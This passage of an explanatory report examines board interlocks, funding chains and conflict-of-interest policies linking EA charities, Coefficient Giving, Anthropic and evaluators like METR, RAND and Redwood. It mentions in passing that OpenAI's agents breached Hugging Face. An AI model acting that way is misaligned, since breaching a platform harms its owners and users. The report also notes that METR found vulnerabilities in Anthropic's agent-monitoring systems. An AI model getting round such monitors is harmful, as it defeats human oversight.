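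The projects got their own boards when they separated, but people from funders and related charities filled many of the seats. 80,000 Hours (2025) named five directors for its new operating company, including Alex Lawsen, a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of 80,000 Hours. A second new body, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. One of its three trustees was the chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker. Anna Weldon, the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer and a former Effective Ventures trustee, joined both boards.

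Effective Ventures' UK arm still exists. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* reports income of £12.1 million and spending of £37.5 million for the year to June 2025. It still lists 80,000 Hours, which had left by then, among the charity's activities.

### GiveWell and Coefficient Giving

Besides the interlocks involving Tuna and Hassenfeld, GiveWell had a director who worked for one of its funders. In May 2025, GiveWell disclosed that Norma Altshuler, a senior program officer for global aid policy at Open Philanthropy, was on its board. Tuna, another GiveWell director, chaired Open Philanthropy, so Altshuler might have found it awkward to vote against her.

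As of April 2026, Coefficient Giving listed four board members for the limited liability company that employs its grantmakers: Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger. Berger used to work at GiveWell, so three of the four have worked there or sit on its board. The separate research nonprofit has the same board, except with Rakesh Mehta in place of Hassenfeld.

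These ties are partly historical, since Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell only in June 2017. The cap on its support for GiveWell's operating costs limits how much GiveWell depends on it, but does not remove the incentive created by Hassenfeld's role. Much of Coefficient Giving's global health money has gone to charities that GiveWell recommends, so he helps govern a funder whose choices affect his own organization's influence.

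Karnofsky is on neither of Coefficient Giving's boards, although some secondary sources still list him. Open Philanthropy's May 2025 list, from four months after he joined Anthropic, did not include him either. The official lists therefore show no interlock or staff seat linking Anthropic to Coefficient Giving through him, but they do not show whether he left the funder's board before or after he joined Anthropic.

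### AI safety nonprofits

Until it left Effective Ventures, its legal sponsor, the Centre for the Governance of AI was in effect under a board that included a funder's employee, as Zabel was a trustee there in November 2022. Effective Ventures' US arm also lists Owain Evans, a researcher at the AI safety group Truthful AI, among its best-paid staff in its return for the year to June 2024. A search for only the names of safety groups could miss both connections.

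The Centre for the Governance of AI now has its own record at Companies House. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which do technical safety research, file Form 990s, as does the Center for AI Safety. These records omit board members' outside employers, so a reader also needs the funder's staff list from the same year to tell whether a board member worked for the funder. Effective Ventures' history does not show whether any of these four organizations has had a funder's employee on its own board.

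### Should a grantmaker sit on a grantee's board?

After FTX's collapse, people in the EA movement argued about whether grantmakers should sit on the boards of charities they might recommend for funding, usually citing Zabel as an example.

Supporters said that large donors often sit on American nonprofit boards. A trustee learns about problems that a charity might leave out of a grant application, and a funder that can see how a charity is run may attach fewer conditions to its money. Moskovitz and Tuna already trusted Open Philanthropy's staff to help give away their fortune, so on this view, having one of those employees also oversee the spending added little risk.

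Critics replied that the two jobs require different loyalties. A trustee must do what is best for the charity, whereas a grantmaker must compare it with other uses of the money and may have to recommend against funding it. Supporters compared holding both jobs to the practice in private equity, where a fund's employees often sit on the boards of companies it owns. The comparison is imperfect because investors and companies both want profit, while a charity and its funder can disagree about what good to do.

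A donor who understands the conflict can accept it, as Good Ventures presumably could. Getting this consent becomes harder as Coefficient Giving advises more donors, because each would need to know about the conflict and agree to it. The charity's other trustees would also have to manage the conflict.

Some critics thought that overlapping roles made conflicts too hard to audit. Someone with *n* posts could put her own interests ahead of each organization's, which gives *n* possible conflicts. She could also favor any one organization over any other, which adds *n*(*n* − 1), for a total of *n*². One person with five posts therefore has 25 possible conflicts, compared with a total of five for five people with one post each.

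Supporters reasonably answered that a shared board member leaves an auditor fewer people to check for friendships with a grantee. Two boards of three members each have six people to check if they don't overlap, but only five if they share a member. Both sides' calculations are correct, but supporters were counting personal relationships, while critics were counting divided loyalties. The critics' calculation is more relevant to Zabel, because the concern was that she owed duties to both the charity and its funder.

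One critic suggested that one funder-linked seat out of five was roughly acceptable, but that one on a smaller board was not. Zabel held one of five seats when FTX collapsed. After the recusals, she was one of three trustees who could decide FTX matters, and after Cotton-Barratt resigned, she was one of two. Rose now holds one of three seats.

Zabel's seat seems easier to defend than the board's small size. Her experience was probably valuable during the crisis, and there is no public evidence that she put Open Philanthropy's interests ahead of the charity's. A larger board could have kept that experience without relying on her so heavily.

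Removing these seats would not by itself make a charity independent of its funder, because the funder could still help choose the charity's leader, which may well matter more than one vote on its board. When the Centre for Effective Altruism chose a new executive director in 2019, Open Philanthropy's chief executive advised the search committee extensively and contributed to the final recommendation, according to a statement from the Centre that a commenter quoted under the 2023 announcement of new US trustees.

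### How the organizations responded

EA Funds tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that the chairs of two of its four funds would step down because they had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff. Max Daniel left the EA Infrastructure Fund on August 2, 2023, and Asya Bergal planned to leave the Long-Term Future Fund that October. The chairs oversaw grantmaking rather than sitting on a charity's board, but their dual roles raised the same concern about divided loyalty.

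It was harder to separate the two funds from Open Philanthropy financially. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' entire operating budget and a substantial part of the two funds' budgets. To help them find other donors, it offered to give two dollars for every dollar they raised, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. If a fund used the whole offer, two thirds of the money from that campaign would still come from Open Philanthropy.

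The advice against serving on grantees' boards is a recent addition to Coefficient Giving's public summary of its policy. In August 2025, Open Philanthropy's version had no passage on nonprofit boards, although the internal policy may already have covered them. The current summary also omits the older version's examples of lasting conflicts, such as an employee whose spouse was an executive at a grantee.

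Under the current policy, anyone who investigates or recommends grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect that work, and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of financial support. For each conflict, the legal team recommends having the employee disclose it to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the employee from the investigation. The recommendation depends partly on how serious the conflict is and whether a suitable replacement is available.

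Coefficient Giving still allows board service "under certain conditions", which the summary does not list. A grantmaker with a conflict may also keep working on a grant if the legal team thinks disclosure is enough. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the policy whether an employee who sits on a grantee's board, as Rose does, must stay out of decisions about the grantee's funding.

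## Do these ties undermine independent evaluation and policy advice?

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers inside Congress. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's closest allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

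The alleged conflict came from Open Philanthropy's ties to the labs, not from a shared director. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board at the time. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licenses that only a few large companies could get. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

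Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the program had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Levine also denied any financial motive and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

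These replies address personal profit better than divided loyalty, because Muehlhauser owed Anthropic a director's loyalty whether or not he owned its stock. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it said they need not hold any particular worldview.

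But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". This weakens the theory that the fellows were serving Anthropic. Politico reported that fellows were close to the writing of AI bills, but it did not show that any of them changed a bill to benefit a backer.

At RAND, a grant and a policy proposal came closer together in time. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September. Also in April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the email's recipients to keep the plan off the public internet. RAND said the plan was not yet final and that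 RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

Open Philanthropy may have funded people who already held its views, so the timing does not show that the grant caused the proposal. Such funding would still influence policy, even if nobody changed their advice for money, because the recipients can then hire staff and brief more lawmakers than their critics can.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

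In 2026, the argument about independence turned to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate organization in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace.

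The new terms give METR more freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require some redactions.

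METR's board matters here because it could share a director with Anthropic or one of its investors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) names one METR director, its former chief operating officer Rajiv Dattani, and links to his page on METR's site. Dattani is not on the boards of Anthropic or Coefficient Giving. He was once a founding adviser to Transluce, but this is an indirect tie to another AI evaluator, not to a lab or a funder. A full check would need every METR director's name, and METR's Form 990 for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

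### What the critics allege

The newsletter writer SE Gyges made the most detailed case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before Anthropic's announcement. Dario Amodei had proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges answered that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has no power Anthropic cannot take away. Joe Bak-Coleman, who has been mapping ties between AI companies and researchers, extended the criticism to evaluators in general. He followed his November post with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) in December.

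Their main claims about METR are of several kinds:

| Alleged link | Kind of tie | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Past money | Gyges |
| METR received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded | Money through an intermediary | Gyges |
| AI companies let METR use their models for free | Gift in kind | METR |
| Several prominent METR employees held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving | Past jobs | Gyges |
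| Early METR work thanks Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president | Past help, current job and family | Gyges |
| Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees | Social | METR's disclosure, quoted by Gyges |
| One person evaluating Anthropic was discussing a job there | Possible future job | METR's disclosure, cited by Bak-Coleman |

None of these ties is an interlocking directorship or a board seat held by a funder's staff, but they may still be harmful. A close friendship could easily affect someone's judgment more than a shared board member would.

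The social ties are the best-supported part of the criticism because METR disclosed them itself. It also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The disclosure Gyges quotes does not specify which employees have these ties or whether they evaluate their friends' employers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which seems an inexpensive way to answer both questions.

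Gyges's other two objections would apply even if METR's staff knew nobody at Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Amodei's bank comparison implies more authority than METR has, and more than METR had previously claimed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

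### Tracing the money

Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), claimed that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. He alleges that Moskovitz put his Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, that its value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. He argues that if the stock fell, the organizations that fund METR could fail.

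His argument starts with Moskovitz's actual investment in the 2021 funding round, which totaled $124 million according to Politico's article. That investment does not establish whether Good Ventures holds any stock today, or how much.

Good Ventures' Form 990-PF for 2025 could show whether the foundation held the stock that December, and at what value. It could not confirm the $7.7 billion figure, which is for mid-2026 and so must be an estimate or come from another record. The figure is not outlandish, since at Anthropic's November share price it would represent only about 0.55 percent of the company. Still, both of Bass's figures are allegations, as is his claim about the portfolio.

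If Good Ventures does own the stock, Moskovitz does not profit personally when it rises, but his foundation has more to give away. Bak-Coleman anticipated the defense that some billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replied that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He is right that the transfer leaves a conflict of interest, though a milder one than if Moskovitz profited personally.

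The next step, from Good Ventures to METR, is weaker. METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving or RAND. METR says it lists only some of its donors.

Gyges answers that the money came through RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces a record of a $10 million gift over three years from Open Philanthropy to RAND in September 2025. The gift was for RAND's work on Canary, its project with METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR had announced about $38 million for Canary in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), including about $17 million for METR itself.

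Coefficient Giving funded a RAND project in which METR takes part. The matching sums do not prove that RAND passed the same $10 million to METR, and the gift's description mentions only RAND's work. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR but admits having no proof. RAND's tax return could show such a grant, because US charities list their larger grants to other organizations, but a payment under a contract might not appear there.

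Even if RAND passed the full $10 million on to METR, METR has other income. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If the $10 million was part of that total, it made up about 14 percent. If it was the 2025 gift, spread over three years, it would provide about $3.3 million a year. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three main areas of work in 2026, so the RAND money would cover about 22 percent of that $15 million. Losing it would hurt METR but probably wouldn't force it to close.

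The claim of dependence would be much stronger if METR's accounts showed that most of its income came from Anthropic's investors, directly or through intermediaries, and that it could not replace the money. Good Ventures would also have to be unable to keep up its grants without the Anthropic stock. METR's $71 million does not rule out such dependence, because neither the announcement's summary nor the public copy of METR's Form 990 would name the donors. METR's list of supporters suggests a more direct route than the one through RAND, since it includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor has been Tallinn, the lead investor in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

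Redwood Research has a more direct funding tie. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving funds it. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan argues that money for outside scrutiny now depends on the value of AI companies. But Coefficient Giving's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, so if the tie affected Redwood at all, it would give Redwood a reason to be harsh on OpenAI.

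### METR's safeguards

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This policy is costly, given the sums Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. But it does not cover investors, and it may not cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then give the money to METR. METR receives money from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both run such funds.

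METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies meter and sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free use for that purpose is hard to object to. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is a subsidy that a company could withdraw. METR could publish the tokens' value so that readers can judge the size of this subsidy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis.

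Under a test in METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of each remaining conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

METR applied this policy in the autumn assessment, disclosing that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A reasonable person might well trust that evaluator's judgments less, since a harsh report could hurt their chances of an offer. This matters far more for the assessment as a whole if the evaluator wrote its conclusions than if they made a minor contribution. Recusal would have been safer, but METR's policy does not seem to require it when disclosure is enough to keep a reasonable reader's trust.

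Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, meaning they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well because it takes no fee. Its operational independence is less clear, since its team works on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's equipment. Neither criterion, as stated, covers friendships or future jobs.

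Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The fee creates a clear conflict of interest that METR avoids, but Accenture did not come from the small community that produced both METR and Anthropic. It may be hard to find an evaluator that has the necessary expertise, takes no payment from the company and has no friends there.

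### What METR found

METR's published work gives some evidence that these ties did not make it lenient. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably have left that out. In March 2026, METR had also reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

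Anthropic's redactions make it harder to judge METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted that evidence generously, so they have to rely more on its independence.

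### The AEF-1 standard

METR has published answers to a checklist from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations. The standard requires that the company being evaluated not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist has more specific questions, including whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors.

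Bak-Coleman objects that the word "simultaneously" lets an evaluator answer no a week after leaving the company, and the wording does allow this. He contrasts it with the rules of the journal *PNAS*, which cover interests from the previous 48 months. His best example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent job. The general duty to disclose conflicts could have covered it, but without a specific question about recent jobs, METR left it out.

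His objection about job offers is only partly right. The evaluator in talks with Anthropic did not yet work there, so METR could correctly answer no to the question about employment. But METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure. The general clause is broad enough to require such disclosure, but it is weak because an organization can satisfy it by disclosing the talks while keeping the person on the evaluation.

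Bak-Coleman also points out that the control clause covers only the company under evaluation, not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

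His last objection is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clauses he quotes support this reading. Good Ventures could own Anthropic stock and fund an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the rule on control, because Good Ventures is not the company under evaluation. The general clause might require disclosure, but evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a donor's investments give the evaluator a conflict of interest.

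A specific question about donors' holdings would be better, and it would have to cover the original source of the money. If METR had to report only on its immediate donors, a reader could trace the $10 million that Gyges describes to RAND but not to its original source.
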